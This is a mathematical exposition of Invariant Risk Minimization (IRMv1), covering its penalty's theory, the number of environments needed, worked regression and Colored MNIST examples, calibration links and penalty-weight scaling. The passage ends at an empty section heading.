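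A linear representation is a $p \times d$ matrix $\Phi$ that turns $d$ inputs into $p$ features. A linear classifier $w$ on those features predicts $w^\top \Phi x = v^\top x$, where $v = \Phi^\top w$, so the predictor is a vector $v$ of $d$ coefficients. $R^e(v)$ denotes the risk as a function of $v$, and $\nabla R^e(v)$ denotes its gradient. As before, the risk must be convex and differentiable.

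Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper concerns the predictors $v$ that split into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that is optimal on $\Phi$ in every environment. Such a split exists if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

This inner product is the scalar derivative. Multiplying the output by a number $w$ moves the predictor along the line through $0$ and $v$, so by the chain rule

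$$g_e(v) = \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,v)\Big|_{w=1} = v^\top \nabla R^e(v).$$

A linear predictor therefore has zero IRMv1 penalty exactly when some representation makes it invariant.

### The proof

Suppose first that the split exists, so $v = \Phi^\top w$ and $w$ minimizes $R^e(\Phi^\top w)$ in every environment. At a minimum the gradient with respect to $w$ vanishes, and by the chain rule that gradient is $\Phi \nabla R^e(v)$. Hence

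$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = w^\top \Phi \nabla R^e(v) = w^\top 0 = 0.$$

For the converse, suppose that $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose single row is $v^\top$, and let $w = 1$. Then $\Phi^\top w = v$, and the gradient with respect to $w$ is $\Phi \nabla R^e(v) = v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$. Only the last step uses convexity. Since the risk is convex in $w$, a zero gradient means that $w = 1$ is optimal in every environment.

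The second half of the proof shows that one fixed number is enough, because if any split works, the split into one feature and the number 1 also works.

Fixing the classifier at 1.0 instead of another nonzero number or vector only changes the scale of $\lambda$. Suppose we fix it at a nonzero vector $\tilde w$ and let $\Phi$ vary among the matrices that give the predictor $v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g_e^2 = (\tilde w^\top \Phi \nabla R^e(v))^2 \le \lVert \tilde w \rVert^2\, \lVert \Phi \nabla R^e(v) \rVert^2$, so the vector penalty is at least $g_e^2/\lVert \tilde w \rVert^2$. The matrix $\Phi = \tilde w v^\top / \lVert \tilde w \rVert^2$ attains this bound in all environments at once. For example, fixing the classifier at 2.0 instead of 1.0 is the same as dividing $\lambda$ by four.

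### Which representations work

The theorem also identifies every $\Phi$ that allows the split. The nullspace of $\Phi$, the set of input directions that the representation maps to zero, must contain all the gradients $\nabla R^e(v)$, because otherwise a different classifier on the same features could achieve lower risk in some environment. The nullspace must also be orthogonal to $v$, because otherwise no classifier on $\Phi$ could produce $v$.

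This determines how much information the representation can keep. Let $k$ be the dimension of the span of the gradients. The nullspace has dimension at least $k$, so the rank of $\Phi$ (the number of independent features) is at most $d - k$. $\Phi$ reaches this limit when its nullspace is exactly the span of the gradients, which is a valid choice because the gradients are orthogonal to $v$. The smallest possible rank is 1, unless $v = 0$.

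In the running example with inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, the rule "predict $X_1$" is $v = (1, 0)$. With the squared loss, the gradient $\mathbb{E}[X(v^\top X - Y)]$ equals $(0, -s)$, which is $(0, -10)$ in one training environment and $(0, -20)$ in the other. Both gradients are orthogonal to $v$, and together they span one dimension, so a valid representation can have rank at most $2 - 1 = 1$, and every valid representation keeps $X_1$ and discards $X_2$. For the compromise that ordinary training finds, $(\tfrac{1}{16}, \tfrac{15}{16})$, the gradients are $(0, 0.31)$ and $(0, -0.31)$. They also span one dimension, but they are not orthogonal to the predictor, so no representation makes it invariant.

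This explains why, in the previous section, the representation $(x_1, c\,x_2)$ with classifier $(1, 0)$ had zero scalar penalty but a vector penalty of $c^2 s^2$. The vector penalty tests one particular split of the predictor into representation and classifier, and that split fails because the representation keeps $X_2$. The scalar penalty tests whether any valid split exists, and using $X_1$ alone as the representation gives one. Predictions on new data depend only on $v$, so it does not matter which split the model used.

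### Nonlinear representations and the missing half of the equivalence

Kamath and colleagues compare the same kinds of classifier when the representation can be any function. Their Lemma 4 covers models with one real output, trained with the squared or logistic loss. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of truly invariant predictors, for which the classifier is optimal among all functions of the features. Let $\mathcal{I}_{\text{lin}}$ and $\mathcal{I}_{\text{scalar}}$ be the sets in which it only has to be optimal among linear functions or among multiples of a single feature. Then, for linear classifiers of any dimension,

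$$\mathcal{I} \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{\text{scalar}} = \mathcal{I}_{\text{lin}}.$$

Every truly invariant predictor $f = w \circ \Phi$ is in the scalar set. If some multiple $c f$ had lower risk in one environment, then $c\,w$ would be a better classifier than $w$ on $\Phi$ in that environment, which contradicts the optimality of $w$. So 1 is the best multiplier of $f$ in every environment. The same argument works for any family of classifiers closed under scalar multiplication, including linear classifiers. For the converse, we can turn a one-feature model into a $p$-feature model by placing its feature along a fixed direction in $p$-dimensional space. A linear classifier can then only rescale that feature.

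Zero penalty is therefore necessary for invariance, but not sufficient. For example, let $X$ be 1 or 2 with equal probability. In one environment the average label is 1 at $X = 1$ and 2 at $X = 2$, and in another it is 3 at $X = 1$ and 1 at $X = 2$. The predictor $f(x) = x$ matches the average label at both values of $X$ in the first environment. In the second, its average error is $-2$ at $X = 1$ and $+1$ at $X = 2$. The scalar derivative weights each error by the output, giving $-2$ and $+2$, which cancel. The penalty is therefore zero in both environments, even though the relation between feature and label differs between them.

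This kind of cancellation cannot happen with mean-zero Gaussian data, as in the running example. With such data, the average label is a multiple of the predictor's output, so if 1 is the best multiplier in every environment, the output equals the average label at every value. With other data, the gap can matter a great deal. Kamath and colleagues find zero-penalty predictors that depend on the shortcut even in a two-input simplification of Colored MNIST.

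### The shape of the zero-penalty set

For the squared loss we can describe the linear predictors with zero penalty geometrically. Let $G_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]$ and $b_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e Y^e]$ now refer to the raw inputs, and let $v_e = G_e^{-1} b_e$ be the least-squares predictor in environment $e$. The condition $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ becomes $v^\top G_e v = v^\top b_e$. Completing the square gives

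$$\big(v - \tfrac12 v_e\big)^\top G_e \big(v - \tfrac12 v_e\big) = \tfrac14\, v_e^\top G_e\, v_e.$$

This is an ellipsoid centred halfway between 0 and $v_e$, with those two points at opposite ends. Each environment has one such ellipsoid, and the predictors with zero penalty lie where all these ellipsoids intersect.

An ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions is a surface of dimension $d - 1$. Each further environment usually removes one more dimension, so $m$ environments leave a set of dimension at least $d - m$ wherever the surfaces cross. With 1,000 inputs and two environments, this set is 998-dimensional, and all the predictors in it have the same penalty. The choice among them then depends on the risk term, which favours shortcuts that lower the training risk.

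Surfaces can also touch without crossing, and then one more environment can remove many dimensions at once. This happens in the running example, where the two ellipses touch at $0$ and at $(1, 0)$ and meet nowhere else.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the intersection can have several separate pieces, one of which contains the useless predictor $v = 0$. This is the geometric reason the penalty is not convex. Halfway between the two solutions of the running example, at $(\tfrac12, 0)$, the penalty is 6.25 in one environment and 25 in the other. A convex penalty that is zero at both solutions would be zero there too.

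### What happens as the penalty weight grows

The theorem describes predictors whose penalty is exactly zero, but training with a finite $\lambda$ only makes the penalty small. Arjovsky and colleagues do not prove in detail that the solutions approach those of the constrained problem as $\lambda$ grows, though the standard argument for penalty methods supports the claim.

Write $R(v)$ for the total risk and $P(v)$ for the sum of the squared scalar derivatives. Let $v^*$ have the lowest risk among predictors with $P = 0$, and let $v_\lambda$ be a global minimum of $R + \lambda P$. Since $v^*$ pays no penalty,

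$$R(v_\lambda) + \lambda P(v_\lambda) \le R(v^*).$$

The risk is never negative, so $P(v_\lambda) \le R(v^*)/\lambda$, which goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows. The risk of $v_\lambda$ also never exceeds that of $v^*$. If the predictors $v_\lambda$ approach a limit, then by continuity that limit has zero penalty and a risk no higher than $R(v^*)$, so it solves the constrained problem.

The first inequality can fail when $v_\lambda$ is only a local minimum, and gradient descent may well end at one. Kamath and colleagues report that common optimizers sometimes ended at local minima even with the squared loss and two binary inputs. To find the global minimum, they listed all the stationary points that respect the symmetry of the problem and compared them.

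For nonlinear representations, the limit of IRMv1 is the constrained problem with scalar classifiers, as Kamath and colleagues stress. Under Lemma 4, that problem may allow predictors that are not truly invariant. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), which studies linear data models, describes IRMv1 as equivalent to the original IRM problem in the limit, which is right if the original problem allows only linear classifiers.

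With a fixed amount of data, an infinite $\lambda$ is undesirable. Kamath and colleagues consider a task with two binary inputs and three environments. One input contradicts the label in 25% of cases in every environment, and the other in 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the environment. On these exact distributions, the constrained problem yields the invariant predictor. When they shift the six percentages by at most half a point to imitate sampling noise, it yields only the zero predictor. IRMv1 gives similar results on both versions while $\lambda$ is small, but on the noisy version its predictor drops abruptly to zero as $\lambda$ increases. They suggest that $\lambda$ should grow only as the number of examples grows.

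### How many environments the guarantees need

A predictor can be invariant across the training environments and still fail in a new one. Researchers measure this difficulty by "environment complexity", the number of training environments a method needs when it has unlimited data from each.

The main guarantee in the 2019 paper, Theorem 9, assumes that the label is a linear function of some hidden stable variables plus independent noise with mean zero. The inputs are a linear mixture of the stable variables and other variables, which may correlate with the noise in any way. A linear map must be able to recover the stable variables from the inputs. Suppose that a representation of rank $r$ has one optimal classifier across the training environments. The resulting predictor is then invariant in all environments if the number of training environments satisfies

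$$m > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

and they lie in "linear general position". In terms of Theorem 4, general position means that for every predictor except the stable rule, the gradients $\nabla R^e(v)$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The proof is then short. The nullspace of $\Phi$ has dimension $d - r$ and must contain all the gradients, which is impossible for any $v$ except the stable rule.

The formula comes from counting dimensions. Stacking the $m$ gradients gives an $m \times d$ matrix. The set of such matrices with rank $d - r$ has $r(m - d + r)$ fewer dimensions than the full space. The predictor $v$ has only $d$ coefficients, so if $r(m - d + r) > d$, the stacked matrix will generically lie outside that set. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition above. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that once $m$ is this large, general position fails only for a measure-zero set of input second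 moments.

For 100 inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs more than 199 environments, one of rank 10 more than 100, and one of rank 50 more than 52. Higher rank helps because it makes the nullspace smaller, and the gradients of wrong predictors rarely fit into a small nullspace. Here $r$ is the rank of a split that exists, so a model trained with a single output can still benefit from a split of higher rank.

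Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. The running example has $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the theorem requires more than three environments, yet two suffice. Adding environments would not make the theorem apply, because at $v = 0$ the gradients are $(-s, -2s)$, which all point in the same direction however many values of $s$ we add. Environments that differ in a single parameter can easily fall into the exceptional set, even if it has measure zero.

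Extending the example shows how two environments can be enough. Give $Y$ any number of stable causes and any number of effects, let the variances of the causes and of the noise in $Y$ scale with $s$, and add independent noise of variance 1 to each effect. If $v_2$ is the vector of coefficients on the effects, the zero-penalty condition has the form

$$s\,h(v) + \lVert v_2 \rVert^2 = 0,$$

where $h$ is the same function in every environment. Two different values of $s$ force $\lVert v_2 \rVert^2 = 0$, and a sum of squares is zero only if every term is. One additional environment thus removes all the shortcuts together.

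### The threshold for classification

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, gives a simpler count of the environments needed for classification and shows what goes wrong with fewer. They use the data model of the counterexample in the previous section, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and Gaussian features. The $d_e$ shortcut features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, and the learner observes an invertible linear mixture of them and the stable features. According to their result, the best invariant predictor is the global minimum of the IRM problem if and only if the number of environments exceeds $d_e$.

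Below the threshold, a learner can combine shortcuts so that their variation across environments cancels. Suppose two shortcut features have variance 1 and means $(2, 0)$ times $y$ in one environment and $(0, 1)$ times $y$ in the other. The sum of the first feature and twice the second has mean $2y$ and variance 5 in both. It looks stable, so the constraint allows it, and using it lowers the training risk. In a third environment, where the features have means $(1, 1)$ times $y$, the sum has mean $3y$, so it is not stable. In general, the learner has $d_e$ coefficients and must satisfy one linear equation per environment. By Theorem 4, these results carry over from linear classifiers to the scalar penalty.

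The sufficiency half of the result needs a correction when the variances differ. The proof assumes two non-degeneracy conditions, one of which requires a certain ratio of variances and coefficients to differ between two environments. The paper treats this condition as almost always true, but with exactly $d_e + 1$ environments the means satisfy only one linear relation, and the ratio is the same in every environment. One counterexample has a stable feature $z_c$, with mean $y$ and variance 1, and a shortcut $z_e$, with mean $y$ and variance 1 in one environment and mean $2y$ and variance 3 in the other. If the labels are equally common, the logit $(1 + \sqrt2)\,z_c + z_e$ has zero scalar derivative in both environments. Its error rates are 9.6% and 6.9%, against 15.9% for the best invariant predictor, so training would select it. The guarantee holds as stated when the variances are equal,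 but generally needs $d_e + 2$ environments when they differ.

This is still fewer than the 2019 condition requires, since Theorem 9 calls for more than nine environments when there are three stable and six shortcut features. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that nothing in the IRM objective encourages the high rank that the theorem's formula depends on. They ran five simulations with these feature counts. With up to six environments, IRM mostly performed like ordinary training. With more, it came close to the best invariant predictor, but only after careful tuning of $\lambda$ and the learning rate.

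Collecting environments in proportion to the number of shortcuts is hard in practice, because a dataset may have thousands of features and only a handful of environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proves that IRM can still fail with too few environments under an additional assumption on how they vary, while the number its own method needs grows only logarithmically. Yoshida and Slavakis try to make up for the shortage by adding synthetic shifts between environments to the penalty.

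### What remains unproved for nonlinear representations

None of these guarantees covers neural networks. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the 2019 result requires both the representation and the classifier to be linear. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would also remove one degree of freedom from a nonlinear $\Phi$, but they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds.

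Arjovsky extends this result to nonlinear representations in his thesis. If the representation has $q$ parameters and $p$ features, more than $q/p$ environments suffice under a nonlinear general-position assumption. A network with a million parameters and 1,000 features would therefore need more than 1,000 environments to meet this condition. The assumption is also very strong. Among other things, it requires isolated solutions of the equations to be unique, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove. Arjovsky calls the result mostly illustrative.

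A second theorem in the thesis needs only two environments and allows any representation. It covers binary labels with discrete hidden causes and one binary effect, where the effect differs from the label at a different rate in each environment. For almost every pair of rates, a truly invariant representation must discard the effect. The theorem applies to $\mathcal{I}$, the set defined by comparing the classifier with all functions, but the scalar penalty only enforces membership of the larger set. Kamath and colleagues show that adding environments need not remove this difference. In their two-input version of the problem, the scalar derivative is a linear function of the rate at which the effect differs from the label. If the derivative is zero at two rates, it is zero at all of them, so adding environments cannot rule out a false solution that has zero penalty in the first two.

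The strongest negative result is the counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues from the previous section, a predictor that has almost no penalty but uses the shortcuts everywhere except near the training data. If the shortcuts are reversed strongly enough in a distant new environment, its error rate exceeds $0.975 - q$, where $q$ bounds the fraction of inputs there on which its predictions differ from those of ordinary training. Adding environments helps only if they come close to covering the range of possible shifts, and in that case ordinary training should do about as well. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. The predictor's penalty is slightly above zero, so an infinite $\lambda$ would exclude it, but telling it apart from the invariant predictor would take a number of examples exponential in $d_e$.

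## Exact calculations: what the penalty measures and what its weight does

The running example is small enough that we can work out by hand what IRMv1 does at a finite penalty weight $\lambda$. The results help explain why people try such large weights. Kamath and colleagues, for instance, sample $\lambda$ from a range between 100 and one million.

### The running example in full

Take the predictor $f = aX_1 + bX_2$. In the environment with variance $s$, the average products are $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2] = \mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = \mathbb{E}[X_1Y] = s$, $\mathbb{E}[X_2Y] = 2s$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_2^2] = 2s + 1$. With the squared loss the scalar derivative is $\mathbb{E}[f(f - Y)]$, so

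$$g_s(a, b) = s\,q + b^2, \qquad q = a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b.$$

Both derivatives vanish only if $10q + b^2 = 0$ and $20q + b^2 = 0$. Subtracting gives $q = 0$, so $b = 0$. With $b = 0$, we have $q = a^2 - a = 0$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. The only predictors with zero penalty are therefore "predict $X_1$" and the useless "predict 0".

The total risk over the two environments is

$$R(a, b) = 15(a + b - 1)^2 + 15(1 - b)^2 + b^2.$$

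| Predictor | Total risk | $g$ at $s = 10$ | $g$ at $s = 20$ | Summed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$ (ordinary training) | 0.94 | +0.293 | −0.293 | 0.172 |
| $X_1$ | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $0$ | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IRMv1 squares the two derivatives separately because they cancel at the solution that ordinary training reaches. If it added them before squaring, the penalty there would be zero for every $\lambda$.

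For the squared loss, the derivative also has a direct interpretation. If $w_e$ is the multiplier that would minimize the risk in environment $e$, then

$$g_e = \mathbb{E}[f^2]\,(1 - w_e).$$

The ordinary solution relies almost entirely on the shortcut, but its best multipliers are 0.985 and 1.008, and the penalty reflects only this small difference. Correcting the scale in the first environment would lower the risk there by only 0.002, from 0.46.

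A penalty this small needs a large weight. The rule "predict $X_1$" has a lower objective than the ordinary solution only if $15 < 0.94 + 0.172\lambda$, which means $\lambda > 82$. The zero predictor never has the lowest objective, since its penalty equals that of "predict $X_1$" and its risk is twice as high.

At $\lambda = 82$ the objective is 15 for both predictors, but it reaches a minimum of about 5.4 at an intermediate predictor, near $0.61X_1 + 0.58X_2$. Training would therefore not switch to $X_1$ at this weight.

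### How slowly a larger weight removes the shortcut

To see what happens as $\lambda$ grows, fix $b$ and choose $a$ to make the penalty as small as possible. The summed penalty is

$$(10q + b^2)^2 + (20q + b^2)^2 = 500q^2 + 60qb^2 + 2b^4,$$

and its minimum over $q$ is at $q = -0.06b^2$, where the two derivatives are $0.4b^2$ and $-0.2b^2$. The penalty that remains is $0.2b^4$.

Near $(1, 0)$ this requires only a small adjustment of $a$, to about $1 - 2b^2$, and the total risk is about $15 - 30b$. So the objective is roughly

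$$15 - 30b + 0.2\lambda b^4, \qquad \text{with its minimum at} \quad b \approx \left(\frac{37.5}{\lambda}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The benefit of using the shortcut is proportional to $b$, while the penalty is proportional to $b^4$, so for small enough $b$ the benefit is always larger than the penalty. Halving the reliance on $X_2$ requires a penalty weight eight times as large.

| $\lambda$ | $b$ by the cube-root formula | $b$ at the exact minimum | Total risk there |
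|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.155 | 0.143 | 11.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.072 | 0.069 | 13.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 14.1 |

The coefficient $b$ stays positive at every finite $\lambda$, because at $(1, 0)$ the penalty and its gradient both vanish while the risk still falls as $b$ increases. If a broken instrument makes $X_2$ read one million, as in the earlier scenario, a model trained with $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ would still be off by about 33,000. IRMv1 therefore fails the worst-case criterion that motivated IRM on this example for every finite $\lambda$, although moderate shifts do little damage. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) gives a general expansion that also predicts that IRM shrinks shortcuts gradually and never removes them completely at any finite penalty strength.

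The cube root is specific to this example. It appears because the two zero-penalty ellipses are tangent at $(1, 0)$, so a predictor can move along their common tangent while both derivatives stay close to zero. The ellipses touch this way when the environments differ only in one overall variance. When the curves cross at an angle, the penalty grows as $b^2$ and the residue shrinks as $1/\lambda$, which is much faster.

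A large weight also creates local minima where training can get stuck. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the objective has one near $(0.25, -0.11)$, a predictor whose outputs are close to zero. The objective's value is 29.8 there and 12.1 at the global minimum. The risk term prevents the zero predictor from being the best solution, but gradient descent can still end up near it.

### Classification: would a different temperature help?

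Let $h$ be the logit of a two-class model, $t \in \{0, 1\}$ the label, and $\sigma(h) = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$ the predicted probability that $t = 1$. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^h) - th$, and its derivative with respect to $h$ is $\sigma(h) - t$. By the chain rule,

$$g_e = \mathbb{E}\big[h\,(\sigma(h) - t)\big].$$

Multiplying the logits by $w$ is the same as dividing them by a temperature $1/w$, which practitioners do to make a classifier more or less confident without changing its decisions. Since the loss is convex in $w$, no change of temperature would lower the loss in environment $e$ when $g_e = 0$. On balance, the model is too confident in that environment if $g_e$ is positive and not confident enough if it is negative. With several classes and one shared multiplier, $g_e$ has the same interpretation for the softmax temperature.

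Colored MNIST provides natural numbers for an example. Suppose a digit's colour indicates the right label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while its shape does so 75% of the time in both. A model that uses only colour outputs $+c$ or $-c$. If colour is right with probability $p$, then

$$g = c\,(\sigma(c) - p).$$

Colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled data, so ordinary training of this model sets $c = \log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. The model then has 85% confidence on every example, which is too low in the first environment ($g = -0.087$) and too high in the second ($g = +0.087$). A model that uses only the shape outputs $\pm\log 3 = \pm 1.10$, which corresponds to 75% confidence, and has $g = 0$ in both environments.

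The mean loss is 0.423 for colour and 0.562 for shape, and the mean penalty for colour is $0.087^2 = 0.0075$. With $\lambda$ multiplying the mean penalty, shape wins when

$$\lambda > \frac{0.562 - 0.423}{0.0075} \approx 19.$$

Using means instead of sums leaves the threshold unchanged, because it divides both terms by the number of environments. Slightly shrinking the colour model's logits lowers its penalty, which raises the threshold from 18.6 to 19.5. In a test environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, the colour model's loss rises to 1.72, while the shape model's stays at 0.562.

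A real network receives both inputs, which makes the shortcut harder to remove. Ordinary training would add the two logits, giving a mean loss of 0.354 and derivatives of only $\mp 0.058$. The shape-only model has a lower IRMv1 objective than this combination when $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. As in the regression, the true minimum near the threshold is a mixture. Unlike in the regression, the zero-penalty curves cross rather than touch. With the squared loss, and inputs and labels coded as $-1$ and $+1$, the weight on colour falls as roughly $105/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large.

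### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies: of all the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, 80% belong to the class. In terms of logits, $\mathbb{E}[t \mid h] = \sigma(h)$. Averaging first over the cases that share a logit turns the scalar derivative into

$$g_e = \mathbb{E}\big[h\,\big(\sigma(h) - \mathbb{E}[t \mid h]\big)\big],$$

which is an average of the calibration errors in environment $e$, each weighted by the logit. A model that is calibrated in every environment therefore has zero penalty.

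Calibration in every environment is also close to what the exact IRM problem demands. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove that a binary classifier calibrated in all training environments is invariant, meaning that a given output implies the same average label in each. Conversely, applying a single adjustment to an invariant classifier's outputs can calibrate it in every training environment without raising its mean squared error in any. In their example, a diagnostic model assigns a 90% probability of illness to certain patients. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

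The scalar penalty measures only one weighted average of these errors, so they can cancel, as they did in the earlier squared-loss example with two input values. A model that outputs logits 1 and 3 equally often also has $g = 0$ if it is underconfident by 12 percentage points at logit 1 and overconfident by 4 percentage points at logit 3.

Wald and colleagues plot the difference between zero penalty and calibration for the two-input simplification of Colored MNIST. Two numbers fully describe a classifier that shares the problem's symmetry, so each such classifier is a point in a plane. In each environment, the classifiers with zero penalty form a curve, while the calibrated ones are a few isolated points. The curves for two environments can intersect at classifiers that are not invariant. In their example, only the correct classifier and the constant classifier are calibrated in both environments.

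To compare how well the IRMv1 penalty and calibration error predict test accuracy, Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ordinary training, IRM and a penalty on calibration errors. They measured each model's IRMv1 penalty and expected calibration error on held-out data from the training environments. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The correlation with accuracy in the test environment was −0.92 for calibration error and −0.59 for the penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty discards useful information, though it comes from a dataset with a single artificial shortcut.

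They also found an error that no temperature can fix. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, they took models trained with IRM and fitted a single increasing function to remap the outputs, using validation data pooled from all environments. Test accuracy, averaged over demographic groups, rose from 40.6% to 69.0%. Remapping can change accuracy only by moving predictions across the 50% line, and a temperature can't do that because it only multiplies the logits by a positive number. Remapping also raised the accuracy of ordinarily trained models, from 63.7% to 77.0%, so the problem is not specific to IRM, but the penalty had not prevented it.

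Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, start from a looser requirement than IRMv1. A model that is overconfident by ten points in every environment is still invariant, because each output corresponds to the same average label everywhere. They therefore measure how much the calibration error varies between environments. IRMv1 also penalizes overconfidence that all environments share. Training can remove this shared overconfidence by shrinking the logits, without changing which features the model uses.

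On Colored MNIST they found that raising $\lambda$ improved calibration in the test environment, as the calculation with colour and shape would suggest. On three other image datasets IRMv1 did no better than ordinary training. To compare models of similar accuracy, they stopped training early at a common threshold. These were the variances of the calibration error across environments:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRMv1 |
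|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (digits at different angles) | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.6 ± 1.7 |
| PACS (photos, sketches, cartoons, art) | 19.9 ± 17.4 | 23.6 ± 1.8 |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 18.0 ± 2.5 | 66.0 ± 5.8 |

Only the VLCS difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Equal calibration errors are also an imperfect sign of invariance, because a model that is overconfident in one environment and equally underconfident in another has the same error in both. For example, the colour-only model's confidence is off by five points in each training environment, in opposite directions, so the variance of its calibration error across the two is zero. The IRMv1 penalty does detect this disagreement.

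### The penalty as a response to small changes in output

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reach the same conditions without splitting the model into a representation and a classifier. They change every output $o$ to $o + \varepsilon\,\psi(o)$, where $\psi$ is any function and $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and ask how the risk responds. To first order the change is $\varepsilon$ times

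$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell'(o, Y)\,\psi(o)\big].$$

If this is zero for every $\psi$, the average of $\ell'$ must be zero at each output value, which for cross-entropy is calibration. IRMv1 keeps a single choice, $\psi(o) = o$, and so reduces a condition at every output value to one equation per environment,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[o\,t] = \mathbb{E}_e[o\,\sigma(o)].$$

Huh and Baidya consider this a fundamental flaw. The full condition requires the average label at output $o$ to equal $\sigma(o)$, so that average must be the same in every environment. In the reduced condition, the right-hand side depends on how often each output occurs, which can differ between environments. Two environments can therefore both satisfy the reduced condition even if their average labels at the same output differ.

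Their alternative, MRI, compares environments directly by requiring $\mathbb{E}_e[o\,y]$ to be equal across them. In the kind of linear model they study, this removes the shortcuts if there are more training environments than shortcut features and the environments differ enough. But, as they acknowledge, the method assumes that the distributions of the label and of the stable features do not change across environments. The running example breaks that assumption. In it, $\mathbb{E}[fY] = s(a + 2b)$, which has the same value at $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if $a = -2b$. The predictor with the lowest risk on that line is the constant 0. The MRI condition therefore excludes the right predictor, where the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

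Their experiments confirm that IRMv1 often ends near zero. In a linear regression with one stable and one shortcut feature, the penalty vanishes at four points: the correct predictor, the zero predictor, and two that use the shortcut, one of which has a lower training risk than the correct predictor. Gradient descent with a penalty weight of 50,000 ended at different points depending on where it started, and most runs did not reach the correct predictor.

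On Colored MNIST with a weight of 10,000, the loss was 0.69 ($\log 2$) in both training and test environments, the same as for a model whose logits are all zero. Yet accuracy averaged 73% in training and 23% in the test environment, so the sign of these tiny logits still tended to follow colour. This can happen because $g = c\,(\sigma(c) - p)$, so shrinking $c$ towards zero removes the penalty just as well as ignoring colour does.

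Switching to the augmented Lagrangian method avoided much of the problem. This method adds a term proportional to each constraint violation and adjusts the term's coefficient during training, so it doesn't need a very large penalty weight. Huh and Baidya used it to raise IRMv1's test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23% to 66%, about the same as MRI's. On their own dataset of wave patterns, where the fine texture is the shortcut, accuracy rose from 52% to 77%, still below MRI's 86%. Much of the penalty's apparent defect therefore comes from the difficulty of minimizing it with a large fixed weight.

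### The weight depends on the scale of the loss

Whether a value of $\lambda$ is large or small depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by $k$ multiplies the risk by $k$ but the squared derivative by $k^2$, so it has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by $k$. Dropping the factor of one half from the squared loss doubles the loss, so the threshold of 82 in the running example becomes 41.

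In regression, the units of the target matter far more. Multiplying the target and the predictions by $c$ multiplies the risk by $c^2$ and the penalty by $c^4$. Someone who predicts house prices in thousands of dollars instead of dollars has to multiply $\lambda$ by a million to solve the same problem. The units of the inputs don't matter in this way, because the coefficients can absorb them. Scale also affects how much each environment contributes to the penalty. In the running example, $g_s$ contains the factor $s$, so the noisier environment usually contributes more.

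Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, show how much scale can matter, using a synthetic regression from the original IRM work in which the stable features cause the target and the target causes the shortcut features. Earlier tests had set the correct coefficients to 1. Xiao and Madhyastha instead drew the weights that generate the data from a Gaussian with mean zero and a scale of either 0.35 or 0.1. They tested each scale in four settings, with and without hidden common causes and with two arrangements of the noise. IRMv1 beat ordinary training in all four settings at a scale of 0.35 but did worse in all four at 0.1.

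Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that IRMv1 does badly when the correct coefficients are far from the dummy classifier's value of 1. This is doubtful, because by the theorem for linear predictors, fixing the dummy classifier at 1 excludes no invariant solution. The scale of the data is a more likely explanation. Smaller weights mean smaller targets and outputs, which weaken the penalty relative to the risk. Each shortcut is then a small multiple of the target plus noise of the same size as before. This makes the shortcuts less informative, so they harm ordinary training less. Either way, Xiao and Madhyastha's practical point is sound, because a comparison at one scale is weak evidence about another.

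### A case where the penalty makes things worse

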